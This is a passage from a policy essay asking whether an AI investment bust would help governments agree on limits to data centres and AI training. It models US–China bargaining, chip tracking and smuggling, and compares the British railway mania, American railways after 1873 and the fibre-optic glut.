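Another part of the essay supports the view that a bust would make limits easier to reach. Ludwig and colleagues argue that an industry has more political power when it expects larger and quicker gains, and they give gold rushes as the classic example. Californian scientists recommended a quota on sardines early in the fishery's history, but the industry opposed it and found other scientists who would say that overfishing was virtually impossible. If Ludwig and colleagues are right, a bust should take away some of the AI industry's political power by lowering the gains it expects.

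The essay also describes a partial exception to the ratchet. Overfishing, dams and habitat loss destroyed many stocks of Pacific salmon, but in the thirty years before 1993 more fish were able to spawn and boats intercepted fewer on the high seas. Alaska then recorded its largest catches, although favourable ocean conditions seem to have helped.

AI companies could also point to fewer jobs than a fishing fleet could. Fishing may be a port's only large employer, while a finished data centre employs few people for its cost. Building data centres employs more people, but a bust would already have stopped new construction. The industry would therefore have to base its case more on the danger to people's savings and to national security.

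Governments might instead pay owners to close data centres, as some have paid fishermen to scrap their boats. A bust would make this far cheaper. Halfway through its life, the illustrative chip has 17,500 hours left. It would earn another $36,750 above its running cost at a rent of $2.50, but only $3,500 at $0.60. Compensating the owners of a million such chips would therefore cost almost $37 billion before the crash and $3.5 billion after it. Owners betting on a recovery would demand more, but governments would still be much more likely to afford it than during the boom.

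### Whether people would stop worrying about AI

A crash might convince officials and voters that companies had exaggerated what AI could do, and that campaigners had exaggerated its dangers. Even Remmelt expects scepticism about AI to be greatest at the bottom of the slump.

In 2024 a writer who was worried about AI risk but also held many AI shares warned other campaigners that a crash would make those who had raised the alarm look foolish for a while, as if they had fallen for another bubble. New policies would then seem less urgent and be harder to pass for some years. Many donors to AI safety work also owned AI shares, so campaigners could lose funding and public attention at the same time.

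The writer didn't think such a reaction would be rational. A crash could happen while the technology was still improving, for example if AI revenue merely failed to double in a year. The writer thought a 50% fall in AI shares might justify adding a couple of years to forecasts of when AI would transform the world, but that it shouldn't greatly change how much effort people put into addressing the risks.

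Even an irrational loss of concern would lower B. In the invented example, suppose the bust lowers C to 30 and L to 20, as the optimists hope, but also lowers B from 100 to 70. The left side is then 42 and the right side is 50, so the government refuses. It would accept only if B stayed above about 83, so a loss of concern of less than a fifth would cancel the effect of the lower C and L.

One reader of the April 2025 post described a cycle in which models stop improving quickly, investors withdraw, and AI companies cut costs, which slows improvement further. A bust of that kind would delay dangerous AI and make a limit less urgent, so governments would be right to worry less. This would become a problem later if investment recovered faster than their concern did.

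In 2024, investors could reasonably doubt that AI would do much valuable work, so it was easier than it is now to predict that concern about AI would fade after a bust. By March 2026, SemiAnalysis was reporting that teams of AI agents were carrying out long sequences of tasks, and predicting that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, would account for at least a fifth of daily software changes by the end of the year. An official who saw AI doing this much work would find it hard to dismiss the technology just because its investors had lost money.

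The industry's financial trouble in late 2026 also had little to do with disappointing technology. Phillips reports that businesses were using much more AI while their spending on it slowed sharply, because cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed prices down. Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at the payments company Ramp, said that a business could now get a lot done with a fairly cheap model. The companies that used AI most were slowing their spending fastest. If this led to a bust, investors would lose money because capable AI had become cheap, so the bust would be weak evidence that AI was harmless.

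That doesn't guarantee that B would stay high. The proposed agreements are mainly about superintelligence. Officials could accept that today's models are useful but doubt that anyone would pay to build much more powerful ones. Newspaper readers might also remember the crash better than its cause.

Voters' opposition to data centres, at least, came before the November sell-off, which Stanciuc reported had pushed the technology-heavy Nasdaq into a correction. Those voters may have cared more about electricity bills than about superintelligence, and if so, their votes are weak evidence about B. The order of events could even help the industry, because if people came to believe that the new limits had caused the crash, they might blame the campaigners for their lost savings, and L would rise.

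The industry would find it harder to benefit from both a rescue and officials becoming less concerned about AI. Companies that ask for help on the grounds that AI is vital to national security have to persuade officials that it is powerful, which gives those officials a reason to keep worrying about it. A government that had dismissed AI as hype would have less reason to save the companies, unless it feared for their workers or lenders. If it did rescue them to protect those workers or lenders, B could fall to 70 while L rose to 35. The left side would then be 42 and the right side 65, a wider gap than before the bust.

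## How a bust would change bargaining between states and the tracking of chips

A bust could make the United States willing to accept a limit and still not lead to an agreement. In the invented example, the United States accepts once the bust has cut C to 30 and L to 20, because 60 exceeds 50. If the bust spares China, it might still have the numbers the United States started with, C at 50 and L at 30. China would then refuse, because 60 is less than 80. The United States' q would probably fall too, since China would lose so much by complying that it might cheat even if it signed.

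C includes national advantage, so it also depends on which country is advancing faster. A limit tends to preserve the current ranking, so a country benefits from agreeing early if it expects to fall behind and from waiting if it expects to catch up.

### A bust in the United States alone

The five largest hyperscalers, all American, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to the research institute Epoch AI. If American investment collapsed while China kept building, the United States would have a large lead that shrank every year, so Washington would want an early freeze while Beijing would gain by waiting. Chinese officials would probably see an American offer as an attempt to keep a lead the United States could no longer pay for. They might still agree in return for a concession such as looser controls on chip exports. They would also have to consider that American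 investors might return within a few years, in which case Beijing would get its best terms during the slump.

The chance of agreement also depends on the type of limit. A ban on new data centres would lock in the American share of the world's chips, which gives Beijing a strong reason to refuse. A cap on the size of training runs would be the same for both countries however many chips each owned, so it would suit the country with fewer.

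*How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance*, published by the London think tank Chatham House in December 2025, describes how an American bust might play out. In this scenario, American companies run short of money, lay off staff, raise prices and turn to defence contracts because the government is a reliable customer. Chinese companies, with state and private funding, then win over developing countries with cheaper open models, which anyone can download and run. Customers who build their systems around these models find it expensive to switch. Washington may respond with new chip controls, and the two countries' approaches to governing AI move further apart, with China concentrating on civilian uses and the West on military ones.

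If this happened, C would rise in both countries, because the US military would depend more on the companies that a limit would restrict, and China would have a larger export market to protect.

Some of the argument is out of date. Chatham House, which treated a bust as only one possible future, attributed fears of a bubble partly to a plateau in language models, but the models have kept improving quickly. Chinese models have also spread without an American bust. The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison warned in *Foreign Policy* in August 2026 that the United States was betting its economy on AI, and the Chinese website Huxiu published a translation, *哈佛大学教授：美国正在豪赌AI，但要是赌输了怎么办？* (2026). According to Huxiu's summary of the essay, Chinese models account for nearly two-thirds of global AI use, measured by the amount of text processed, and their prices are about 1% of American ones. If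 those figures are even roughly right, a bust would speed up a change already well under way.

Wide use of cheap Chinese models could make the Chinese government more willing to cap training. American companies depend more on being ahead because they charge high prices for the most capable models. A company that sells a cheap, adequate model loses less if nobody is allowed to train a better one.

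Allison is mainly concerned about American power. He thinks a failed bet on AI could do more economic damage than the crashes of 2000 or 2008, disrupt defence planning and badly weaken other countries' confidence in the United States. After such a failure, an American president might find it especially hard to propose AI limits to China, because domestic opponents would call the proposal a second defeat.

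### A bust in China alone

For about three months in 2026, the fall in AI shares was almost entirely in Chinese companies. According to The Straits Times' *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026), the STAR50, an index of leading Chinese AI and chip companies, lost 40% in less than four months, while the Nasdaq was down only 6% from its October record. Nobody could identify a clear trigger, but traders mentioned high prices, tax bills and the threat that the United States and others would ban Chinese equipment from their data centres.

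The fall makes China look less insulated than Chatham House supposed. Beijing had been encouraging households to put their savings into shares to fund the AI boom, and AI companies made up 42% of the value of Chinese shares. Schwartz (2026), in *Why China's AI bubble is bursting*, writes that Chinese developers often give their models away and charge for processing power, and that the resulting price competition has made investors doubt that revenue can pay for more powerful models. The strategy that Chatham House expected to win customers may therefore leave developers short of money for the next model.

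Investment may hold up better than these share prices, however, particularly where the state pays for it. China also has less AI investment to lose. Goldman Sachs has put Chinese spending at 15–20% of what American hyperscalers were expected to spend. The STAR50's fall wiped out about $480 billion, which Baker (2026), in *China's AI Bubble Burst*, calls trivial next to the sums at stake in the United States. Alphabet alone lost about $500 billion in value in a single day in late October.

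If only China had a bust, Beijing would have more reason to want a freeze, because American companies would be pulling further ahead. Washington, however, would have more reason to wait. The American boom would still be under way, so C and L would be as high as before, and officials who favour chip controls could argue that the pressure on China was working.

The diplomacy of 2026 fits this account only loosely. The two governments agreed to set up the channel for AI incidents at the September summit, in the middle of the Chinese slide. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs, though the governments also planned a memorandum on preventing military crises. In November the United States tightened its chip controls three days before the presidents met again. The trouble at Chinese AI companies evidently did not lead Washington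 to offer concessions, but there is no evidence that it caused the new controls either. An incident channel also requires both sides to give up very little, so it is a poor guide to how they would bargain over a cap.

### A bust in both countries

If both countries suffered a bust, both could pass the acceptance test. With C at 30 and L at 20 for each, both governments would compare 60 with 50 and accept, provided that they still took the dangers seriously and trusted each other as much as before. Neither would be pulling ahead, so each would gain less by waiting. An offer would also look less like weakness, since the other side would have the same reasons to make one. Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital, followed a crisis that hit several major financial centres together.

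But the two countries might not expect to recover at the same speed. Beijing can order state bodies to invest, while Washington depends more on private investors regaining confidence. On 27 November China's cabinet called on state investors to buy more shares, and the market had its sharpest rally in two years, according to Gulf Times' *Why Beijing is starting to worry about sliding stocks* (2026). The rally slowed the next trading day, and analysts at Barclays thought a lasting recovery would need better earnings and more private confidence. If Chinese leaders nevertheless believed they could end a slump by decree, they would see an advantage in waiting even during a shared bust.

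An offer looks less desperate if a government first made it before the crash. If Washington had proposed a cap during the boom, Beijing would learn little about how badly Washington needed one from hearing the proposal again in a slump. This is another reason to draft proposals early, besides Kingdon's point that policy windows close quickly. Other countries could also put the proposal forward, although a bust would hurt those that supply the chip industry too. South Korean memory makers and the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines would lose American orders and might want to sell more to China.

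### What China did with idle data centres

China's experience of overbuilding offers some evidence of how a government treats idle capacity. A building boom began in 2022 with a state project, "Eastern Data, Western Computing", that placed data centres in western provinces with cheap energy. Experts were warning of a glut by October 2024, according to The Star's *Tech war* (2024). By the following summer, the industry ministry had licensed at least 7,000 computing centres. Four people told Reuters that the centres were using only about 20–30% of their capacity (Malay Mail, 2025). A state research centre gave a use rate below 5%, but that figure refers to ordinary processors in privately owned servers, not AI chips.

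Investors and local governments had assumed that public bodies would buy the computing power, so they built without checking demand. Many of the remote sites responded too slowly for real-time services. They also used both Nvidia and Chinese chips, which are hard to combine in a single service.

TechSpot reported that the monthly rent for a server with eight H100s fell from about 180,000 yuan to 75,000, or from about $4.30 per chip-hour to roughly $1.77. Some operators shut their sites because running them would have lost money, even though $1.77 is far above the $0.40 running cost in the earlier example. This is probably because a data centre has to pay for staff and cooling even when most of its chips have no customers. The running-cost rule therefore works better for a chip with a tenant than for a nearly empty data centre, and in a severe glut operators might switch off more chips than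 the rule predicts.

Beijing responded by restricting new construction. In 2025 the state planning agency reviewed the whole sector, applied stricter checks to projects planned after 20 March and barred local governments from small projects. It also intended to require new projects to have a buyer for their computing power and to meet a minimum rate of use. More than 100 projects were cancelled in 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023.

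The government looked for customers for the existing centres. The industry ministry and three state telecoms companies worked on a network to pool spare computing power and sell it through a national cloud service, with standard connections across the country by 2028. Gong (2025) reported in *China unveils plan for unified computing power network* that the ministry wanted common standards and a system for identifying computing resources by 2026.

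State investment in these centres also continued, rising from about 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, with another 12.4 billion by July 2025. Beijing seems to have regarded idle chips as a wasted national resource. A government with that view might readily agree to build fewer data centres during a glut, but it would be less willing to accept a cap on training that left even more chips idle.

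The comparison with the United States is limited because local governments backed thousands of the Chinese centres, while private companies own most American ones. The US government would have less direct control over what happened to idle chips unless it had bailed out their owners. American data centres might also be easier to reuse because the largest ones have more uniform equipment.

China's measures created some of the tools an international limit would need. Officials now have experience approving data centres one by one, and an identification system would help them locate chips. Foreign inspectors would still need access to that information and a way to check it.

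### Who ends up with the chips

Verification, meaning checks that a state is keeping its promise, is easier when a few large companies own most of the chips. The five hyperscalers' share of compute was already rising before any bust, from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI has no complete list of the smaller owners but thinks neoclouds are probably the most important group.

A bust might continue the consolidation of neoclouds. In *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, Feeley (2026) quotes Elon Musk's prediction in October that more than 200 neoclouds faced "guppy-level death and consolidation". Feeley expects companies with good credit and their own power supplies to buy the failed ones cheaply.

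Lenders could also keep a failed company's chips together. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, describes a $5 billion loan to xAI that lets the lenders take over its 200,000-chip cluster near Memphis after a default and rent it to other AI companies. They would have good reason to leave the cluster in place, because it needs a team that knows how to keep it working. McNulty reports that about 9% of such chips fail each year. At that rate, inspectors would have to account for about 18,000 broken chips a year at this site, and an owner could cheat by reporting working chips as broken.

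Feeley thinks most of a failed neocloud's value will be in its site and grid connection, and that buyers will treat its chips as ageing stock. The chips might then scatter, because a buyer who wants the power for newer chips could sell the old ones to anyone.

Something similar may already have happened in Malaysia. A data-centre company ended its contract with Megaspeed, a neocloud that American officials were investigating for smuggling, and gave 68.4 megawatts of its power to another tenant, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. The company replaced Megaspeed quickly, but that does not determine where the previous tenant's chips go.

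### What chip smuggling shows about evasion

Smuggling despite American export controls gives some idea of how hard it is to track chips once they are sold. Epoch AI estimated in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

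Epoch AI estimated the scale of chip smuggling to China in two ways. One estimate started with chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing on the way to legitimate buyers, then added an allowance for undetected cases. The other multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each probably sold. The two methods gave central figures of 530,000 and 700,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators find about a quarter of all smuggling, but considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

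Small sales are common. Reporters found more than 70 dealers in 2024, many of them selling dozens of chips a month. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found Chinese universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips through obscure companies. It also found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Tom's Hardware has reported that used Nvidia chips reach Chinese data centres through the grey market. Bankruptcy sales in a bust could supply these dealers.

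Yet two cases account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged chip diversions. One involves employees of the server maker Supermicro, and the other involves Megaspeed. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Neither case has been proved, and large schemes may be easier to discover than small ones. Still, the cases suggest that one medium-sized company with unclear owners can be a bigger problem than hundreds of small buyers. If such companies bought failed neoclouds, inspectors would have fewer owners to check but no more reason to trust them.

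A few missing chips weaken a strict limit on training more than a limit on only the largest runs. A training run at the threshold in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, 10²⁴ operations, takes about a million hours on one H100. One dealer described a single order of 2,000 chips, which could finish such a run in three weeks. The same chips would need 57 years for a run a thousand times larger. The whole smuggled stock could finish that larger run in about two months, but only if someone gathered it in one place, where inspectors would be much more likely to notice it.

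Smuggling under export controls is also an imperfect guide to cheating on a treaty. Washington imposed the controls alone, and selling the restricted chips is legal inside China. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), buyers can redirect chips after import, hide behind shell companies and blur the line between civilian and military use. Under a treaty, Beijing would have agreed to help prevent this, and if it did so, evasion should be harder than it is now. But Beijing would have to include the smuggled chips in any honest declaration, so Washington might need to promise in the treaty not to seize them or punish the buyers.

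In the invented example, suppose chips from bankrupt neoclouds scatter and Washington's q falls from 0.6 to 0.45. With C at 30 and L at 20, the left side is 45 and the right side is 50, so the government refuses a limit that the bust would otherwise have made acceptable. If well-known companies bought the chips instead and q rose to 0.7, the left side would be 70. The government would then accept the limit even if lobbying by those richer companies raised L to 35.

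Governments could influence which of these happens. A company in bankruptcy has to list its assets for the court, which gives officials an unusually good opportunity to record its chips and require buyers to report later sales. Officials can also review buyers on security grounds, as American officials did in the sale of the bankrupt cable company Global Crossing to Asian investors, and block unsuitable ones. Such rules would have to be ready before the first large failures, because a register started afterwards would miss the chips already sold.

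## Railway and telecoms crashes

Both sides of the argument depend on guesses about how investors, officials and voters would behave after an AI bust. The railway and fibre-optic crashes provide evidence of how they behaved after earlier busts. In each case, investors overbuilt a new network and lost a great deal of money. The comparison with AI depends on what happened to the surplus capacity, whether the industry lost political influence, and whether governments then adopted limits.

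### Britain's railway mania

A British railway company needed an act of Parliament to build, mainly because it had to force landowners to sell. Parliament could therefore refuse any line, as some people would like governments to be able to refuse a data centre, but it approved many. According to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010), the railway mileage it approved rose from 91 in 1843 to 4,538 in 1846. Individual investors supplied nearly all the money. In 1847 they spent about £44 million on construction, when the national government's budget was about £50 million.

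Railway shares fell by 66% between their peak in August 1845 and their low in April 1850 (Campbell and Turner, 2012, *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*). Construction kept growing for two years after shares peaked, and reached an estimated 6.7% of British output in 1847 (cited in Campbell and Turner, 2015, *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*). That is a far larger share than AI data centres take of American output now. The bust in investment began only in 1848.

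Companies kept opening lines throughout the slump. The table combines figures from Odlyzko's 2010 paper and Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, with parliamentary returns for the miles authorised in 1848 and 1849.

| Year | Miles authorised | Miles in service | Annual revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 805 | 2,240 | £3,280 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2,536 | £3,470 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 3,142 | £3,300 |
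| 1847 | 1,354 | 3,945 | £2,870 |
| 1848 | 371 | 5,127 | £2,560 |
| 1849 | 16 | 5,996 | £2,100 |
| 1850 | 8 | 6,621 | £2,080 |

Revenue per mile fell by 40% between 1845 and 1850, but total revenue rose from about £8.8 million to £13.8 million because the network had grown. Shareholders suffered because the new lines cost more and earned less than promoters had promised. The East Anglian Railway, for example, expected to spend £8,786 a mile and take in £1,070 a year. It spent £18,342 and took in only £687 in 1855.

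Odlyzko explains that companies finished their lines because they had already spent so much that they preferred a small return to none. The running-cost rule also applies to unfinished projects. A half-built line is worth completing if it will earn more than the remaining cost, whatever the company has already lost. An AI company with a half-built data centre could reason the same way, so construction might continue for a year or two after a crash in share prices.

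The surplus shrank mostly because companies never built about a third of the railways that Parliament had authorised. An 1846 act made it easier for shareholders to dissolve companies that had not yet won approval, and an 1850 act let approved companies abandon their lines. Lines that opened usually stayed open, even if they duplicated others. The economic historian Mark Casson has estimated that 13,000 miles of well-planned track could have provided the same social benefits as the roughly 20,000 miles that Britain eventually built. William Quinn, a historian of bubbles, told Harford that the inefficient layout still causes problems (*Are bubbles good, actually?*, 2025).

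### Railway companies in Parliament

Many members of Parliament had financial ties to railway companies when the bust began. The historian Geoffrey Alderman counted 86 railway directors in the House of Commons in 1847. *Railway Directors in Parliament* (2012) argues that Alderman counted some members more than once because they sat on several boards, and puts the true number at 60, or about 9% of the House. About a quarter of members had invested in railway shares.

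Members of Parliament could not sit on the committee that judged a line if they or their constituents had an interest in it, but two members could each approve the line the other wanted. In *Private Benefits, Public Vices*, Esteves and Geisler Mesevage (2021) used the committee rules to identify members who could trade votes, then tested whether their projects were approved more often. They attribute nearly a quarter of the approved railway bills to such trades. The companies that benefited were worth less than others on the stock market, which cost investors between a third of 1% and 1% of national output.

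The crash ruined George Hudson, the industry's most powerful figure and the MP for Sunderland. He ran four of Britain's largest railway companies and used money from new investors to pay dividends to existing ones. Shareholders discovered the fraud in early 1849. As an MP, Hudson could not be arrested for debt while the Commons was in session, and he eventually fled to France.

But the industry as a whole gained influence. In February 1866, The Spectator counted 120 members of the Commons who helped to manage railways, a looser category than directors. Alderman counted at least 106 railway directors in the Commons in every year from 1868 to 1879. If he overcounted by as much as he seems to have in 1847, the true minimum would be about 74, still more than the 60 in 1847. The number did not fall below 50 until the early twentieth century.

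Mergers also left the surviving companies larger. Campbell and Turner checked every railway journey in the 1843 and 1850 timetables for an alternative route. They found none for 67% of the sections of line in 1843, but for only 29% in 1850. Established companies had responded to new competitors by building branches and buying rivals. They might all have earned more if nobody had expanded, but a company that didn't expand while the others did would have lost its traffic. AI companies that keep building because their rivals do are in a similar position.

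### What Parliament did about railways

The most ambitious attempt to control the railways came as the boom was starting. In 1844 William Gladstone, then minister for trade and later prime minister, proposed to cap railway profits and give the state a right to buy the companies. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, 16 of the bill's 48 clauses dealt with purchase, and the state could have bought a company after 15 years, whatever it earned.

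The companies fought the bill and Gladstone retreated. Atta-Darkua, Bruner and Miller (2024) write in *Investor reactions to legislative liberalization and the run-up in British share prices* that the revised bill applied only to new lines and ruled out price controls and government purchase for at least 21 years. They argue that it also encouraged mergers, because a company that took over another line gained a new 21 years of protection. Under the *Railway Regulation Act, 1844* (Irish Statute Book), the government's purchase price was 25 years' profits, and companies could sometimes ask arbitrators for more. The Act left the decision whether to buy to a future Parliament.

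The state could first use this option in the mid-1860s, when it covered about five-sixths of the network. By coincidence, the next financial crisis hit at the same time. The London finance house Overend, Gurney failed in May 1866, and several railway companies that depended on borrowing, including the London, Chatham and Dover, could not pay their debts. Lower profits would have reduced the purchase price, but a royal commission advised against purchase in 1867 and the government bought nothing. Hansard's *Government Control of Railways* records that in 1888 a Glasgow MP was still asking for an inquiry into using the act. The state finally took over the railways in 1948, under a different law.

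This suggests that a ready proposal and a weakened industry are not enough to produce reform. In the acceptance test, the crisis probably lowered C and L, but few politicians thought private ownership was harmful enough to justify ending it.

Parliament also struggled to keep a regulator. From 1844, a Railway Board assessed new lines and wanted to plan a national network. Parliament ignored 35.5% of its recommendations, and the government disbanded it in July 1845, a month before shares peaked. In August 1846, with shares falling but construction still rising, Parliament created a separate Railway Commission, which ministers promised to strengthen the following year.

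Britain's Railway Commission introduced a bill in 1847 and then withdrew it. In an 1848 debate, recorded in Hansard as *The Railway Commission*, the Commission blamed a crowded parliamentary timetable. Bankes, a member who wanted to abolish the Commission, blamed opposition from landowners and railway companies. He complained that it had cost £17,000 in little more than a year, compared with about £3,000 a year for railway supervision before it. Henry Labouchere, the minister defending it, replied that there were many more miles to inspect. Gladstone sided with Bankes, arguing that the Commission had never received the duties that would have justified the expense.

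Parliament abolished the Commission in August 1851 and returned its powers to the Board of Trade, a government department. The slump seems to have made the Commission easier to abolish, because members of Parliament were looking for savings and companies were proposing almost no new lines for it to assess. An AI regulator whose main job was to approve new data centres could also become easier to abolish after a bust.

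The website *Railway Mania* argues, more hopefully, that government policy was mostly ineffective until the commercial crisis of 1847, when bolder action became more feasible and the government took its most successful measures. But the best-known of these measures calmed the panic without restricting the railways. In October 1847 the government allowed the Bank of England to issue more notes than the law permitted.

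The first important new restriction after the crash was the Railway and Canal Traffic Act of July 1854, passed nearly nine years after shares peaked. The Act was a response to worries about mergers, and it required companies to serve all their customers without unfair preference. Companies could still propose new lines, and Parliament had already approved 940 miles of them in 1853. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) describes another boom that added about as much track as the first, partly because the government had relaxed its rules.

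Restrictions on dangerous practices usually came from accidents instead. Murray, in *Privatizing Rail, Avoiding the Pitfalls*, notes that railway safety laws often followed them. After a runaway train killed dozens of people near Armagh in June 1889, Parliament acted within three months to require better signalling and automatic brakes on passenger trains, which many companies had resisted for years. The Commons still had roughly as many railway directors as in 1847, so L was probably still considerable, but the accident had raised B. Remmelt prefers a crash to an accident as an opportunity for AI limits, but the railway record suggests that an accident is the better opportunity.

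### American railways after 1873

The United States had a worse railway crash and eventually adopted stronger regulation. On 18 September 1873, Jay Cooke & Company, the bank financing the Northern Pacific Railway, failed. The New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days, and a long depression followed. Railway construction fell from around 7,000 miles a year in the early 1870s to under 2,000 in 1875.

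Dozens of railway companies defaulted, but most trains kept running. Courts appointed managers to operate bankrupt lines while owners and lenders argued over the losses. The network grew during the depression, from about 70,000 miles in 1873 to about 93,000 in 1880.

The campaign to regulate freight charges began before the crash. Farmers and merchants in the Midwest complained that railways charged too much, and often charged more for a short journey on a route without competition than for a long one with it. Illinois and Minnesota passed the first "Granger laws", named after the Grange, a farmers' organisation, in 1871. Illinois strengthened its law in May 1873, four months before the crash. Iowa and Wisconsin followed in 1874, less than a year after the crash, so it could look like the cause of the laws if one considered only those two states.

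American states have similarly begun to restrict data centres before any bust. MacCarthy reported in October 2026 that Texas and New York had halted construction of new AI data centres, and that Pennsylvania and Oregon had imposed new limits. If AI investment collapses in 2027 and more states restrict data centres, it will be hard to tell how much the collapse contributed.

The depression made some of the Granger laws harder to keep. Railway companies told legislators that limits on freight charges were driving investors away, and states that wanted more track feared this was true. Minnesota replaced its strict law in 1875, Wisconsin weakened its own in 1876, and Iowa gave up fixed maximum charges in 1878. The slump raised C, because a state that kept its law seemed to be giving up investment it badly needed. A state that had counted on new data centres could reach the same conclusion about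 limits on AI.

The Supreme Court strengthened the states' legal position in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). It upheld limits on what Chicago grain warehouses could charge, reasoning that a business "affected with a public interest" must accept some public control. It applied the same principle to railways in related cases. But the warehouse law dated from 1871, before the crash.

Congress first regulated the railways nationally with the Interstate Commerce Act of February 1887, more than thirteen years after the panic. The immediate cause was an 1886 Supreme Court decision that stopped states from regulating charges for journeys across state borders. The act required "reasonable and just" charges, banned secret discounts, and created the Interstate Commerce Commission to enforce the rules. It did not restrict construction, and companies built nearly 13,000 miles of railway that year, a record.

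Historians disagree about how much the railway industry opposed the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887. In *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), Gabriel Kolko argued that many railway executives wanted federal regulation because their own agreements had failed to stop price wars. If Kolko is right, the railway companies were partly like tin and rubber producers, who also looked to governments to limit competition. However, the act banned railway companies from agreeing to share traffic or revenue, and many of them had wanted such agreements to be made legally binding.

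During the depression, Thomas Scott, one of the country's most powerful railway executives, spent years asking Congress to guarantee the bonds of the Texas and Pacific Railway, and Congress refused. Yet when railway workers struck against wage cuts in 1877, President Rutherford Hayes sent federal troops to restore order. Evidently, the government could consider an industry important enough to protect its operations even when the industry was too unpopular to get a subsidy.

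### The fibre glut

A false claim about internet traffic helped cause the overbuilding of fibre-optic networks. In the late 1990s, executives at WorldCom, whose subsidiary UUNET ran one of the largest internet networks, said that traffic was doubling every hundred days. A US Commerce Department report repeated the figure in 1998. Traffic may have grown that fast briefly around 1995 and 1996, but Odlyzko, then at AT&T's research laboratory, and his colleague Kerry Coffman estimated in 1998 that it was doubling about once a year.

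Over three years, traffic grows almost 2,000-fold if it doubles every hundred days, but only eightfold if it doubles every year. A company that believed in the faster rate could build a huge network and still expect to run out of capacity.

Odlyzko puts the cost of the new American long-distance networks at about $100 billion. Widely quoted nationwide totals range from about 40 million to more than 80 million miles of fibre, probably because they include different networks. By one common estimate, less than 3% of the country's fibre was in use in 2002. New equipment made the glut worse by letting each strand carry many times more data. Wholesale prices on the busiest routes fell by roughly 90% within a few years.

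The low share of strands in use makes the waste look greater than it was. Digging a trench costs far more than adding another strand to the cable, so a sensible company installs many more strands than it needs at first. AI companies have no similar reason to buy spare chips, because the thousandth chip costs about as much as the first. Using only 3% of a data centre's chips would therefore be a much greater failure than using 3% of a cable's strands.

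Global Crossing, which had built a network linking 27 countries, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. WorldCom followed in July, after admitting it had hidden billions of dollars in costs. It had more than $100 billion of assets on its books, which made its bankruptcy the largest in American history until then. Both companies' networks kept running. WorldCom cut its debts in bankruptcy, changed its name to MCI, and became part of Verizon in 2006.

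Other buyers paid a fraction of the original cost. Level 3, a fibre company that had survived the crash, bought several competitors and, in 2011, Global Crossing. The Indian company VSNL, part of the Tata group, agreed in 2004 to pay $130 million for an undersea network that had cost the conglomerate Tyco more than $2 billion. Google was looking for unused fibre by 2005. Over the following decade, the networks that investors had written off carried online video and cloud computing.

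Cheap fibre helped create new companies that were much larger than the ones that failed. This is probably the most worrying part of the precedent for people who want to limit AI. A bust could make the next wave of AI cheaper to develop, and a government that relaxed because investment had collapsed might be unprepared for it.

### Telecoms policy after the crash

Congress acted fastest on accounting. After the energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001, the House of Representatives passed a fairly mild reform bill, while a tougher one faced strong opposition in the Senate. WorldCom admitted on 25 June 2002 that its accounts were false, and the Senate passed the tougher bill unanimously in July. President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act on 30 July, nine days after WorldCom filed for bankruptcy.

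The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts and created a new body to oversee auditors. It is the best example in these cases of a Kingdon window, because a bill was ready when the accounting scandal drew attention to the problem it addressed. After an AI bust, similarly fast action would probably concern circular financing or off-balance-sheet commitments. That could slow the next investment boom but would not limit what companies were allowed to train.

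The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, began to regulate the strongest companies more lightly. A 1996 law required the established local telephone companies to rent parts of their networks to new competitors. Many of these competitors had borrowed heavily and failed in the crash. In 2003 the FCC decided that the established companies would not have to share most of their new fibre connections to homes, partly to encourage them to invest. By early 2005 it had also ended the cheap access to telephone networks that many remaining competitors relied on.

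Court rulings against the earlier rules pushed the FCC in the same direction, so the crash was not the only cause. But the crash had removed many of the companies that would have defended the rules and had strengthened the argument that regulation was discouraging investment. Later in 2005 the FCC let two of the established local companies, SBC and Verizon, buy AT&T and MCI, the country's two largest long-distance companies. The telecoms industry lost many companies, but the largest gained political weight, much as some of Remmelt's critics expect in AI.

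### The sale of Global Crossing

The sale of Global Crossing is the closest precedent for tracking chips in bankruptcy. In August 2002, Hutchison Whampoa of Hong Kong and Singapore Technologies Telemedia agreed to pay $250 million for 61.5% of the reorganised company. Because the buyers were foreign, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments, reviewed the sale for threats to national security.

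American officials worried that Hutchison's links to the Chinese government could give Beijing access to sensitive communications. Hutchison offered to give up any active role in running the network, but withdrew in April 2003 when the review dragged on. The Singaporean company took over its share. President Bush approved the sale that September, and it closed in December, sixteen months after the original agreement.

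As a condition of the sale, the government had the buyer sign a security agreement that required Global Crossing to run its American network from inside the United States and to have American citizens handle sensitive work. The Washington Post reported in 2013 that officials could visit the control centre at half an hour's notice, and that the agreement became a model for others with foreign-owned cable companies.

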